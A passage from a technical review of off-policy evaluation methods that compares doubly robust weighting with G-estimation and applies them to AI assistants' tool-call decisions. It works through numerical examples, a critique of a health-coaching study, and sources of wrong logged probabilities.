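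Jiang and Li assume that the analyst knows the behaviour probabilities and use the outcome model only to reduce variance. They tested the method on 5,000 sequences of random actions in Mountain Car, a benchmark with three actions and, in their version, 100 steps. The doubly robust estimator had lower errors than weighting for all four target policies when they divided the data well between fitting the outcome model and computing the correction. Even with a constant guess in place of the outcome model, it beat weighting most of the time. In a sailing simulation, a version of weighting that divides by the sum of the weights did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

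They also prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the logs have finitely many possible actions and observations and the analyst assumes nothing about how the history affects what happens next. This estimator reaches that bound if its outcome model is perfect, though a biased estimator can have a smaller total error. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill build on the method and report mean squared errors that are often orders of magnitude below those of earlier estimators.

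### One right model at each decision

With $K$ decisions, there are $K$ behaviour models and $K$ outcome models, so "one of the two is right" can mean two things. *Sequential Double Robustness in Right-Censored Longitudinal Models* (Luedtke, Sofrygin and colleagues, 2017) calls an estimator doubly robust if it converges to the truth when all the behaviour models are right or all the outcome models are. A sequentially doubly robust estimator needs only one of the two models to be right at each decision, and which one can vary between decisions. For ten decisions, that allows $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of right models instead of two.

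For models fitted on separate data and a target policy that does not randomise, the bias of the recursion is

$$\text{bias}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\Big[\rho_1\cdots\rho_{j-1}\Big(1-\frac{b_j}{\hat b_j}\Big)\big(\hat q_j-q_j\big)\Big],$$

where $b_j$, $\hat b_j$, $q_j$ and $\hat q_j$ all refer to the target's action. Each term is the single-decision bias multiplied by the weights of the earlier steps. One right model at each decision makes every term zero, so the recursion appears to have the stronger property automatically.

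The way the analyst fits the outcome models matters in practice. The usual method works backwards and fits $\hat q_1$ to the predictions $\hat v_2$, so an error in the second outcome model also makes the first one wrong, even if the first has the right form.

Suppose that in the coding log the outcome model for the help decision leaves out the task's state. It then predicts the average score of all tasks with help, which is 52. The behaviour model for help is right. For the planning decision it is the other way round. The outcome model has the right form, but the behaviour model takes the chance of a plan from an outdated configuration file, which gives 60% instead of 50%. Each decision has one sound model. But the usual fit gives $\hat q_1=52$ for tasks with a plan, and the estimate for always planning and always asking for help is

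$$52+\frac{0.5}{0.6}(55.6-52)=55.0,$$

which is 0.6 points too low.

The analyst can remove this error by fitting $\hat q_1$ to the corrected values $G_2$ instead of to $\hat v_2$. With the right behaviour model for help, $G_2$ averages 55.6 among tasks with a plan, so $\hat q_1$ and the estimate are both 55.6. Luedtke and colleagues show that fitting to corrected values makes the estimator sequentially doubly robust. Two widely used estimators, published by Bang and Robins in 2005 and by van der Laan and Gruber in 2012, are not sequentially doubly robust. They converge if the outcome models are right from some decision onwards and the behaviour models are right before it, but not in the reverse case, as in the example.

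For an outcome between 0 and 1, the corrected value $G_2$ can be far outside that range when a behaviour probability is small, and the regression then has to fit these extreme values. Luedtke and colleagues therefore also develop a version whose predictions always stay within the range of the outcome.

G-estimation and dWOLS do not need this extra step, because they already work backwards with corrected outcomes.

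### Which models each method needs

The table compares the two methods for a single decision with overlap and no unmeasured confounding. With several decisions, the same conditions apply at each decision if the analyst fits the weighted estimator's outcome models to corrected values.

| Behaviour model | The weighted estimator also needs | G-estimation also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Nothing | The right blip |
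| Wrong | Right predictions for the target's actions | The right blip and the right treatment-free model |

In the first row, the weighted estimator has a clear advantage. Suppose the behaviour model is right, but the outcome model assumes that the tool has the same effect on every task. G-estimation then gives the constant effect of 0.153 from the previous section. Applying the identity to this effect gives the estimates below, with and without a deduction of 0.17 of a success per call.

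| Policy | True value | Estimate | True value after costs | Estimate after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.580 | 0.586 |
| Call on hard tasks only | 0.700 | 0.679 | 0.615 | 0.594 |
| Never call | 0.550 | 0.603 | 0.550 | 0.603 |

The weighted estimator returns the true values even if it uses the same faulty outcome model. With G-estimation, never calling the tool appears to be the best policy after costs, but it is the worst of the three.

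The errors differ because the identity corrects only the records where the target policy would have acted differently. Always calling would change the action on 600 tasks, where the true average effect is 0.133, close to 0.153. Never calling would change it on 1,400 tasks, most of them hard, where the true average effect is 0.229. A wrong blip therefore matters less when the target policy mostly agrees with the log.

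If the behaviour model is wrong, G-estimation needs the whole outcome model to be right, while the weighted estimator needs it to be right only for the actions the policy takes. Suppose the behaviour model is the constant 0.7 and the outcome model is right for tasks with a call but predicts 0.717 for every task without one. The weighted estimator still gives 0.75 for always calling, because it doesn't use the predictions for tasks without a call. G-estimation with the same treatment-free model gives 0.707, even though its blip has the right form.

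So whenever G-estimation has a guarantee, the weighted estimator has one too. This supports the view that G-estimation adds stability but no extra protection against bias, although that view has an exception when overlap fails. The added stability is also less certain than it seems.

The estimating equation for G-estimation does not divide by an estimated probability, but solving it can amount to the same thing. If the blip has a separate parameter for each kind of history, the solution is

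$$\psi(h)=\gamma(h)+\frac{(b-\hat b)(f-\hat f)}{b(1-\hat b)}.$$

In the earlier example, the behaviour model put the chance of an unaided attempt on a hard task at 1% instead of 10%, and the outcome model predicted a success rate of 0.35 for these attempts instead of 0.30. The weighted estimate for never calling the tool was 0.325, compared with a true value of 0.55. G-estimation with separate parameters estimates the tool's effect on hard tasks as 0.80 instead of 0.30. The identity then also gives exactly 0.325, because the two estimators are algebraically the same here.

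With a single constant effect, the same wrong models give an effect of 0.124 and a value of 0.623. The value is still wrong, but much closer to 0.55, because the easy tasks now largely determine the effect. The stability comes from sharing parameters across histories, so an analyst who makes the blip more flexible to avoid the errors in the table above gives up some of it.

Sharing parameters can also protect against bias when overlap fails. Suppose the assistant had called its tool on every hard task, with a success rate of 0.60, and that the tool raises the probability of success by 0.10 on every task. G-estimation can still estimate this effect from the easy tasks. The logged success rate would be 0.725 and the assistant would have made 1,500 calls, or 0.75 per task, so the estimate for never calling is 0.725 − 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.65, which is correct. This requires only the behaviour model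 and the blip to be correctly specified. The weighted estimator has no data on hard tasks done without the tool, so half of its estimate depends entirely on the outcome model's predictions for them.

But, as in the overlap example in the first section, the log cannot confirm that the effect is the same on hard tasks.

### Evaluating a rule that ignores part of the history

The coarse blip is needed to find the best coarse rule, but not to evaluate a given one. Evaluation uses the identity with only the full blips and the action the rule would choose for each record. For example, one coarse rule calls the tool only on long prompts, and in the log 80% of short prompts and 20% of long ones are easy tasks. On short prompts, the rule would drop 400 calls on easy tasks and 180 on hard ones, which removes 94 successes. On long prompts, it would add calls on 100 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, which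 adds 34 successes. With a net loss of 60 successes, the rule's value is 0.71 − 60/2,000 = 0.68.

Using the coarse blips of 0.14 and 0.26 in the identity would give 0.693. These blips are correct averages over all short and all long prompts, but the assistant called its tool more often on hard tasks, so the records that need a correction are not representative of either group.

The weighted estimator can also evaluate the rule without a coarse blip. The numerator of each importance weight depends only on prompt length, because the rule does, but the denominator must be the probability of the logged action given the full history. Both models must include difficulty, even though the rule does not use it. Fitting both on prompt length alone, to match the rule, instead gives an estimate of 0.706.

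### G-estimation with machine learning

Lewis and Syrgkanis developed a version of G-estimation for long histories with many variables. In the doubly robust version, the treatment-free model depends on the later blips, which the analyst also has to estimate. Lewis and Syrgkanis avoid this by using only predictions that the analyst can make before estimating any blip:

1. With cross-fitting on two halves of the log, fit models that predict the final outcome and each current and later action from the history at each decision. Where the blip depends on the history, predict the terms of the blip instead of the action itself.
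2. Subtract these predictions from the actual values to get residuals.
3. At the last decision, regress the outcome residuals on the action residuals. The coefficients are the blip parameters.
4. Go back one decision, subtract the estimated effects of later actions from the outcome residuals, and repeat the regression.

The first step can use any machine-learning method. The blip must still be linear in its parameters, though Lewis and Syrgkanis offer a version that selects the relevant terms from a long list.

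This method is Neyman orthogonal but not doubly robust. Neyman orthogonality is a weaker property, which means that small errors in the fitted predictions have only a second-order effect on the estimated blips. If each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, confidence intervals for the blips and for the policy's value are valid in large samples.

The difference matters if the behaviour model stays wrong. Suppose that in the tool log the outcome predictions are perfect but the behaviour model is the constant 0.7. The residual of the action is then $A-0.7$, and the regression gives

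$$\psi(h)=\frac{b(1-b)}{b(1-b)+(b-0.7)^2}\,\gamma(h).$$

This is 0.086 for easy tasks instead of 0.10, and 0.208 for hard ones instead of 0.30. The identity then gives 0.742 for always calling the tool and 0.595 for never calling it. Standard G-estimation would give 0.75 and 0.55 with the right treatment-free model. An analyst who is confident of learning the behaviour model well loses little by using the orthogonal version, but that version does not protect against a behaviour model that omits an important variable.

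In simulations with 450 state variables and two treatments, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 91% to 94.5% of the time with 500 sequences and 94% to 95% of the time with 2,000. Lewis and Syrgkanis found similar results for the values of policies. These simulations favour the method because all the relationships were linear and only a few of the variables mattered.

Anyone who implements the value estimate as printed will get the wrong sign on its correction term. The paper defines this term as the logged action's features minus the target's, so by the paper's own identity it should be subtracted, but the formula adds it. In the tool log, the printed formula would give 0.67 for always calling instead of 0.75.

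### Comparing many policies that decide when to act

With both methods, an analyst generally has to refit models for every target policy, because the blips and the outcome predictions depend on what the policy does later. This becomes impractical when comparing thousands of policies. Nie, Brunskill and Wager (2020), in *Learning When-to-Treat Policies*, solve the problem for policies that choose when to make a single change, such as starting a drug or switching off a ventilator.

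Their method divides the benefit of treatment into steps. Suppose a policy starts treatment in week 3 of a five-week study. Its advantage over never treating is the gain from starting in week 3 instead of week 4, plus the gain from week 4 instead of week 5, plus the gain from week 5 instead of never. In general, if the policy starts at time $\tau$,

$$V(\pi)-V(\text{never})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{never}}\Big[\sum_{t=\tau}^{K}\big\{\mu_{\text{now}}(H_t)-\mu_{\text{next}}(H_t)\big\}\Big].$$

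Here $\mu_{\text{now}}$ is the expected outcome of starting at once, and $\mu_{\text{next}}$ is the expected outcome of starting one step later. The average is over the histories that would arise without treatment. These gains don't depend on the policy, so the analyst estimates each one once, with a doubly robust correction. To evaluate another policy, the analyst only changes which gains to add up. Nie and colleagues call this the advantage doubly robust estimator.

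The log contains fewer untreated patients over time, so the estimator gives those who remain a larger weight, equal to the inverse of their estimated probability of still being untreated. The estimator does not correct for errors in this weight, so Nie and colleagues state that the method is "not doubly robust in the usual sense". If the behaviour model is wrong, the estimate can be biased even when all the outcome models are right.

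They tested it in two simulations with ten time steps. In the first, the policy decides when to stop a costly treatment. The analyst sees only a noisy measure of the patient's health and uses only its latest value, so both kinds of model are somewhat wrong. In the second, the policy decides when to start treating a tumour and whether to use an invasive treatment, and the data come from a randomised trial with known probabilities. The table shows mean squared errors for one noise setting of each simulation, averaged over all the policies compared and 50 runs.

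| Logged sequences | Stopping, weighting | Stopping, new method | Tumour, weighting | Tumour, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.328 | 0.107 | 1.38 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 0.282 | 0.062 | 0.365 | 0.043 |
| 20,000 | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

The gain in the quality of the chosen policy was smaller, as can happen when an estimator is inaccurate about every policy but still ranks them fairly well. With 1,000 sequences in the stopping simulation, the policy that looked best under the new method had a true value of 0.763, compared with 0.741 for the policy chosen by weighting and 0.779 for the best policy in the class.

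Nie and colleagues also compared methods for evaluating a single policy. The ordinary weighted doubly robust estimator was slightly more accurate than theirs, and both did much better than weighting alone or an outcome model alone. Nie and colleagues recommend the ordinary estimator for a policy the analyst has already chosen.

### Policies chosen on the log that evaluates them

When the analyst uses the same log to choose a policy and to estimate its value, the estimate tends to be too high. Suppose a log has 100 tasks on each of 20 topics. The assistant called its tool on half of the tasks in each topic, and the true success rate is 0.50 with or without the call. The observed rates still differ by chance. Their difference within a topic has a standard error of 0.10, so the higher of the two averages 0.54. A policy that calls the tool only on topics where calls had the higher success rate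 in the log will therefore appear to have a value of about 0.54, although its true value is 0.50.

Adding more topics of the same size would not reduce this optimism, because the error has the same direction in each topic. It would only shrink the standard error of the overall estimate, making the optimistic estimate more convincing. With 20 topics, the standard error is about 0.016, so an ordinary 95% interval around 0.54 would already exclude the true value.

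Double robustness does not help, since both models in the example are correct. The proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes a fixed target policy, but here the policy depends on the same chance variations as the estimate.

The remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the log and evaluate it on another. In the second half of the example log, the tool is no more likely to do better on the topics where it did better in the first half than on other topics, so the estimate averages 0.50. The estimate is less precise, however, because only 1,000 tasks are left for evaluation, which raises the standard error to 0.022. The analyst must keep all the steps of a conversation or a patient's history in the same part, since otherwise the two parts would share some chance variation.

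Jiang and Li point out that the analyst can fit the outcome model on the same part of the log that produced the policy, because only the records in the final average have to be independent of the policy and the model. The two halves of the log can also swap roles, as in cross-fitting. But if each half produces its own policy, the average of the two estimates is an estimate of the average value of two policies, each learned from half of the data, and not of the value of the policy that the analyst would learn from the full log.

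The estimate is again too optimistic if the analyst evaluates many policies on the second part and reports the highest estimate. Using a lower confidence bound gives some protection. In another Mountain Car experiment, Jiang and Li generated candidates from four different splits of the data and mixed each with the behaviour policy in ten proportions. They scored each candidate by its estimated value minus a multiple of the standard error, and kept the behaviour policy if no candidate scored better. Doubly robust scores led to much larger improvements than weighting, mainly because weighting led them to reject policies that differed too much from the behaviour policy.

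These candidates were mostly good, and subtracting nothing for uncertainty worked best. Jiang and Li then repeated the experiment with candidates trained to perform as badly as possible. With those candidates, smaller deductions made the choice less safe for both estimators. With 5,000 sequences and the same deduction, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as weighting.

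## AI policies that specify only some decisions

When a developer instructs an AI assistant to use its calculator more often, the instruction specifies only the decision to use the calculator. It leaves other decisions open, such as how to word the answer. A policy can be incomplete in three ways, which lead to different values and estimators.

### Three ways to leave something open

A coarse rule ignores some recorded variables but still determines the action in every case, so it has a single value.

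A component policy fixes one decision and leaves the rest of the output to the existing system. In *ToolGate* (2026), for example, a gate decides whether to run each tool call the agent proposes. Such a gate might help because, on five benchmarks, an agent's answer was the same just before and just after 78.3% of its tool calls. The value of a component policy is the average outcome if the policy makes its one decision and the existing system does everything else. This value is also a single number, but it can change whenever the developer updates the system.

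A set-valued policy names the permitted actions and leaves someone else to choose among them. The policy has a range of possible values until someone specifies how they will choose, and a single value after that. The tool log contains an example of each case.

| Kind of policy | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse rule | Call the tool on long prompts only | 0.68 |
| Component policy | Always call the tool, and let the assistant write the rest | 0.75 |
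| Set-valued policy | Call the tool on easy tasks, do either on hard ones | 0.60 to 0.75 |

Medicine has component policies too. *Grace periods in comparative effectiveness studies of sustained treatments* (Wanis, Sarvet and colleagues, 2022) discusses rules that let patients go up to three months without their blood-pressure drug. Under a "natural" grace period, patients take the drug as they otherwise would until the limit forces them to take it. Two drugs can then appear to differ just because patients take them differently. In an extreme case, everyone on one drug takes it every month and everyone on the other takes it every third month, although both groups follow the same rule. A "stochastic" grace period removes this difference by deciding at random each month whether a patient takes the drug. The two versions define different values, and Wanis and colleagues show that they can also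 require different assumptions about confounding.

The same ambiguity arises when a developer compares two search tools and lets the assistant decide what to do with the results. The comparison measures the tools together with how the assistant uses their results. That is the right quantity for someone who will deploy this assistant, but the result may not hold for a different assistant.

### A range of values until someone chooses

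*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes set-valued policies for doctors because several treatments often have nearly the same expected outcome. To define the value of such a policy, the paper adds a choice function that assigns a probability to each permitted action.

The policy in the table requires a tool call on easy tasks and permits either action on hard ones. If the assistant never calls the tool on hard tasks, the value is (0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60, and if it always does, the value is 0.75. Choosing at random on hard tasks gives 0.675. If the assistant still calls the tool on 90% of hard tasks, as before, the success rate on those tasks is 0.57 and the value is 0.735. More data cannot narrow the range from 0.60 to 0.75, because the range comes from the unspecified choice on hard tasks, not from sampling error.

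Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that random choice gives a lower bound if the people who choose do better than chance. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) more cautiously assume that people take the worst permitted action at every step. They warn against permitting every action that looks nearly optimal on its own, because that judgement assumes later choices will be optimal. If each of ten choices can lose 5% of the best value still achievable, together they can lose about 40%.

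When the existing chooser picks within the set as before, the analyst needs only the probability that the logged action is a permitted one. Let $g_C(h)$ be this probability and $m_C(h)$ the mean outcome after permitted actions. The doubly robust estimator is

$$\hat V_C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat m_C(H_i)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i\in C(H_i)\}}{\hat g_C(H_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat m_C(H_i)\big)\Big].$$

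Its bias has the usual form, an average of $(1-g_C/\hat g_C)(\hat m_C-m_C)$. On hard tasks the policy permits both actions, so $g_C$ is 1 and the analyst needs no behaviour model there. Weighting alone counts twice each of the 450 successes on easy tasks with a call, and counts once each of the 570 successes on hard tasks, giving 1,470 successes in 2,000 tasks, or 0.735. The estimate assumes that the chooser behaves as before, but a doctor who sees a shortlist may choose differently from one who has never seen it.

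### Why the text drops out of the weight

The main advantage of a component policy is that the analyst can ignore the probability of the text. Let $d$ be the tool decision and $t$ everything the system writes afterwards, including the query it sends to the tool and the final answer. The behaviour policy produces this output with probability $b(d\mid h)\,b(t\mid h,d)$. The component policy replaces only the decision, so its probability is $\pi(d\mid h)\,b(t\mid h,d)$. The importance weight is therefore

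$$\frac{\pi(d\mid h)\,b(t\mid h,d)}{b(d\mid h)\,b(t\mid h,d)}=\frac{\pi(d\mid h)}{b(d\mid h)}.$$

For a policy of always calling the tool, a call on an easy task has weight 2 however long the answer is. If the policy also changed the text, the weight would have to include the ratio of the text's probabilities under the new and old policies. If each of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) were 5% more likely under the new policy, this ratio alone would be about 17,000. *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes that an LLM assigns near-zero probability to most of what a different policy would write.

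The outcome model also becomes simpler. It predicts the outcome from the history and the tool decision, averaged over the texts that the existing system tends to write. G-estimation, dWOLS and the weighted doubly robust estimator then all apply without a model of the text, with the tool decision as the action.

Bottou and colleagues derive the same cancellation for Bing's advertising system. They write the probability of everything in the log as a product of nine factors, including those for the user's query, the choice of eligible advertisements and the user's clicks. Replacing the model that scores the advertisements changes only one factor, so the weight contains only that factor. The analyst does not need to know how users decide what to click. Rerunning the logged queries through the new system would require that knowledge, because a different page might have received different clicks.

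The reduction in variance grows with the number of steps. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) studies agents that choose among subroutines, each of which runs for several steps. If the subroutines stay the same, only the choices among them contribute to the weight. For a task of $H$ steps and subroutines of at least $J$ steps, the worst-case variance then falls from the order of $2^H$ to $2^{H/J}$. With 60 steps and six-step subroutines, it falls from the order of $2^{60}$ to $2^{10}$. If a developer instead rewrites one three-step subroutine that runs once per task, and leaves the choices among subroutines unchanged, only those three steps need weights. In a simulated taxi task with unreliable sensors, estimates for policies built from multi-step subroutines had errors about an order of magnitude smaller than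 those for policies that chose every step separately.

### When a forced call is a different action

The cancellation requires $b(t\mid h,d)$ to be the same function in the log and under the new policy. This does not always hold, because an assistant may write differently after a forced tool call than after a call it chose itself.

Anthropic's *define tools*, developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the interface forces a tool call by writing the start of the model's reply. The model therefore gives no explanation before the call, even if the prompt asks for one, and forced calls do not work with the model's reasoning mode. Albert (2024), in *Tool choice*, shows the difference with Claude Haiku 5.5. Given a tweet describing a great meal, the model reasoned about it and replied without a tool when free to choose, but called a sentiment-scoring tool with no reasoning when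 forced. For a tweet about adopting cats, the forced reply also contained a calculator call that the developer had not requested.

Several newer Claude models don't support forced tool calls, so the developer has to name the tool in the prompt instead. Changing the prompt changes the context for every word that follows, so the text probabilities may no longer cancel.

Suppose that forced calls in the tool example succeed 10 percentage points less often than chosen ones. The estimate from the log for always calling the tool is still 0.75, but forcing every call would achieve only 0.65, below the existing assistant's 0.71. Forcing a call only on the 600 tasks where the assistant would not have made one would achieve 0.72. Double robustness cannot correct this error, because the log has no forced calls to fit either model to. The error is a failure of consistency, like the one caused by the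 two versions of the tool in the first example. Blocking calls raises the same problem, since an agent whose planned search was blocked may answer differently from one that never planned to search.

When a model reasons before a tool call, the decision to make the call is hard to locate. An analyst can place the decision after the reasoning and treat the reasoning as part of the history. But once the model has written that it will use the calculator, it almost always does, so overlap fails. Placing the decision before the reasoning can restore overlap. The reasoning is then part of the text $t$, and a forced call would have to come with the reasoning that normally precedes an unforced one.

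Experiments support both placements to some extent. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that a detector of unnecessary calls in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average precision of 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning, where 1 is perfect. Whether the model makes an unnecessary call therefore seems to depend largely on the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases read the tool decision from a model's internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. Changing those activations reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. The reasoning also became longer, so even this gentler intervention changed the text.

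The direct way to test whether forced calls give the same results as chosen ones is to run both on the same tasks. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran seven models without a tool, with a required call and with a free choice. On 500 requests to describe an entity, Llama 3.2 3B always searched the web when free to choose, and it scored 0.70 under both the free choice and the required call. The matching scores are reassuring, but because the model always searched, they don't show what happens when it is forced to make a call it would have avoided. The set-up also makes matching scores more likely, because the model decides whether to call the tool in a separate step before it writes the answer.

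Requiring a search worsened the answers to 32% of the 150 requests that GPT-OSS-120B already answered with high factual accuracy on its own. An outcome model can account for this kind of harm if the log shows which tasks the assistant handles well unaided, but not for harm from a badly written search query that appears only when the call is forced.

### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) evaluates component policies on a deployed system. The coach, built on a Qwen3 model, answers questions about data from wearable devices. Seven students used it for 23 sessions over several days, producing 350 turns, and rated 280 of them from one to five stars.

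The policies control two decisions in each turn: which tool to use (none, web search, code or email) and whether the style is concise or detailed. The language model still writes the text, so the weight is the tool ratio times the style ratio. The system had not logged the probabilities of these decisions, so Ozolcer and Bae fitted a behaviour model for each. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. The tool error is large because the weight divides by the predicted probability. If the coach searches the web in 30% of similar turns and the behaviour model predicts 14%, the tool ratio for a policy that always searches is about 7 instead of 3.3. Ozolcer and Bae also capped weights at 50, but this affected at most 0.29% of turns.

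They estimated two outcomes, an objective score and satisfaction. The objective score is +1 for a successful tool call, −1 for a failed one and 0 for no call, plus a small signal for engagement. For this score they used only weighting, normalised by the sum of the weights, so there is no outcome model to correct for errors in the behaviour model. For satisfaction they used the weighted doubly robust estimator. Because a fifth of the turns had no rating, they also divided the correction term by the estimated probability that a turn was rated. The resulting estimate is right if the outcome model is right, or if the behaviour model and the rating model are both right.

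A total score combines satisfaction, tool success and engagement, with weights that depend on the user's health literacy. The gated policy uses simple rules to decide when to call a tool, and the personalised policy adjusts these rules for health literacy. All estimates treat each turn as a separate decision, so they exclude any effect of a tool call on later turns.

| Policy | Objective | Satisfaction (z-score) | Total (95% interval) |
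|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Gated | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Personalised | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Ozolcer and Bae conclude that always using a tool has the highest average value but harms users with low health literacy and high self-efficacy (confidence in their own abilities). The differences between always and never using a tool were:

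| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Objective | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

### Numbers that do not fit together

Tool calls in the log succeeded 81% to 86% of the time, so a turn with a call received about 0.63 on average for tool success, and a turn without one received zero. Always using a tool should therefore have a much higher objective score than never using one, but its estimate is 0.10 lower. Either the "small" engagement signal is about 0.7 lower with tools, or most calls would fail if the coach made one in every turn.

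Always using a tool also has lower estimates for the objective score and satisfaction, yet its total is 0.26 higher. Ozolcer and Bae explain that the columns do not add up because the total uses different weights. Those weights can reverse the order, since for users with high literacy the total gives tool success more weight than engagement. But even if every user had high literacy, a lead of 0.63 in tool success would raise the total by only about 0.16.

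The subgroup results are harder still to reconcile with the averages. If each overall difference is an average of the four subgroup differences, users with low literacy and high self-efficacy would have to account for at least 55% of the turns to give −0.10 for the objective score, but at most 28% to give −0.03 for satisfaction. Estimates from a small sample with normalised weights need not average exactly, but a conflict this large suggests that the estimates are unstable or on different scales.

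### The logged-mean check

All four satisfaction estimates are z-scores between −0.62 and −0.66, which means they lie that many standard deviations below a mean rating. Their interpretation depends on which ratings were used to calculate the mean. If it was the logged ratings, the existing coach would score about zero and all four policies would be far worse. The logged ratings averaged 4.02 stars with a tool and 4.38 without, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9, so the estimates would correspond to about 3.6 stars, below both averages.

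To be that much better than both extremes, the coach would have to choose well when to use a tool, and using one would have to change a turn's rating by more than one star on average, up or down. Always and never using a tool have almost the same estimate, so even a perfect chooser would gain only half the average size of that change. A more ordinary explanation is that the policies share a style. The gated policy in the paper's simulator gives concise answers by default, and highly rated messages in the log were longer than poorly rated ones (2,123 characters versus 1,275). The zero point could also come from some other set of ratings, or the correction for missing ratings could be wrong. For the missing ratings to explain the whole gap, the unrated turns would have to have averaged about 1.4 stars if rated.

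An analyst can narrow this down by evaluating the behaviour policy. When the target policy equals the behaviour policy, every importance weight is 1, and the estimator should return the logged mean, apart from sampling error and any adjustment for missing ratings. Here it should return a z-score near zero. A result near −0.6 would suggest a problem with the scale, the code or the rating model, in which case the four policies might be no worse than the existing coach. The results table has no row for the existing coach, but Ozolcer and Bae have released the rated messages and their code, so others can run the check.

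A wrong behaviour model can still pass this check. In the tool log, an analyst might use the constant 0.7 as both the behaviour model and the target policy. Weighting alone then returns the logged mean, 0.71, because every weight is 1 even if the constant is wrong. The doubly robust estimator with the right outcome model returns 0.69, the true value of calling the tool on a random 70% of tasks. The difference of 0.02 shows that the behaviour model is wrong.

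### What seven users can support

With seven people split into four subgroups, at least one subgroup has only one person, and there the effect of literacy and self-efficacy is indistinguishable from the effect of that person's other traits. The overall comparison also provides little evidence. If six of the seven users did better under one policy, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

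The intervals in the table understate this uncertainty because they come from resampling the 23 sessions as if sessions with the same user were independent. Ozolcer and Bae estimate that differences between users explain only 1.6% of the variance in ratings. At that share, the 280 ratings would estimate an average about as precisely as 170 independent ratings. At a share of 10%, they would be equivalent to about 57, and seven users are too few to tell whether the share is 1.6% or 10%.

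## How the behaviour model of an AI log comes to be wrong

Ozolcer and Bae had to fit a behaviour model because their health coach had not stored the probabilities of its decisions. Clinical researchers nearly always have to do the same, since doctors don't record a probability with each prescription. A language model, however, computes a probability for every token before it draws one. A developer can record these probabilities as the model acts, or recompute them later by running the logged text through the model again. An analyst who has neither the records nor the model must infer the probabilities from the choices in the log.

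If the recorded probabilities are right, the behaviour model is right too, and weighting alone is unbiased given overlap and no unmeasured confounding. An outcome model can still make the estimate more precise, but double robustness matters as protection against bias only when the recorded probabilities are wrong. This happens surprisingly often, even though the probabilities come directly from a computer.

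### Recorded probabilities

A log may store a different distribution from the one the token was sampled from, because developers often adjust a model's probabilities before sampling. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier, and top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list such settings among the causes of wrong probabilities. Their remedy is to report the distribution the system sampled from.

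Suppose the assistant in the tool example samples at temperature 0.5, which squares the odds in a choice between two options. On hard tasks, the model's unadjusted probability of calling the tool is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Sampling raises the odds to 9 to 1, which gives the 90% call rate in the log. On easy tasks, the probability stays at 0.5. If the log stores the unadjusted probabilities, weighting with them gives estimated values of 0.81 for always calling the tool and 0.46 for never calling it. The true values are 0.75 and 0.55, so the tool's benefit appears to be 0.35 instead of 0.20.

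Top-p sampling can also hide a lack of overlap. If the model gives a tool call a probability of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.9, the assistant never works without the tool, although the unadjusted distribution shows a 5% chance that it will.

Li and colleagues also warn against filtering responses by their reward. Suppose a system deletes half of all failed sessions before anyone analyses the log. Every stored probability may still be exact, but the logged success rate of tool calls on hard tasks rises from 0.60 to 540/720 = 0.75. Double robustness doesn't help, because the outcome model learns the same inflated rate.

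### Recomputed probabilities

Recomputing the probabilities is quick, since a model can score a finished text in a single pass. But the results can differ from the original probabilities even with identical model parameters. Developers usually generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute probabilities for training with separate software. Researchers call the resulting difference training-inference mismatch.

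*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to rounding and to different implementations of the same mathematics. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can change with the number of requests processed together. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote "that" after "The problem states", but the training software, using the same parameters, gave a colon and a line break as the most likely continuation.

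Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the mismatch on about 12 million tokens each for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The table shows differences in log-odds between the two engines.

| | Dense | Mixture of experts |
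|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Share of differences larger than 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest difference | 2.13 | 19.38 |

Small rounding errors can change which subnetworks a mixture-of-experts model uses. In a smaller sample of positions, the two engines selected different subnetworks in 3.7 of 24 layers on average. This explains only part of why the mismatch was larger than in the dense model, because it was also larger at positions where all the selections agreed.

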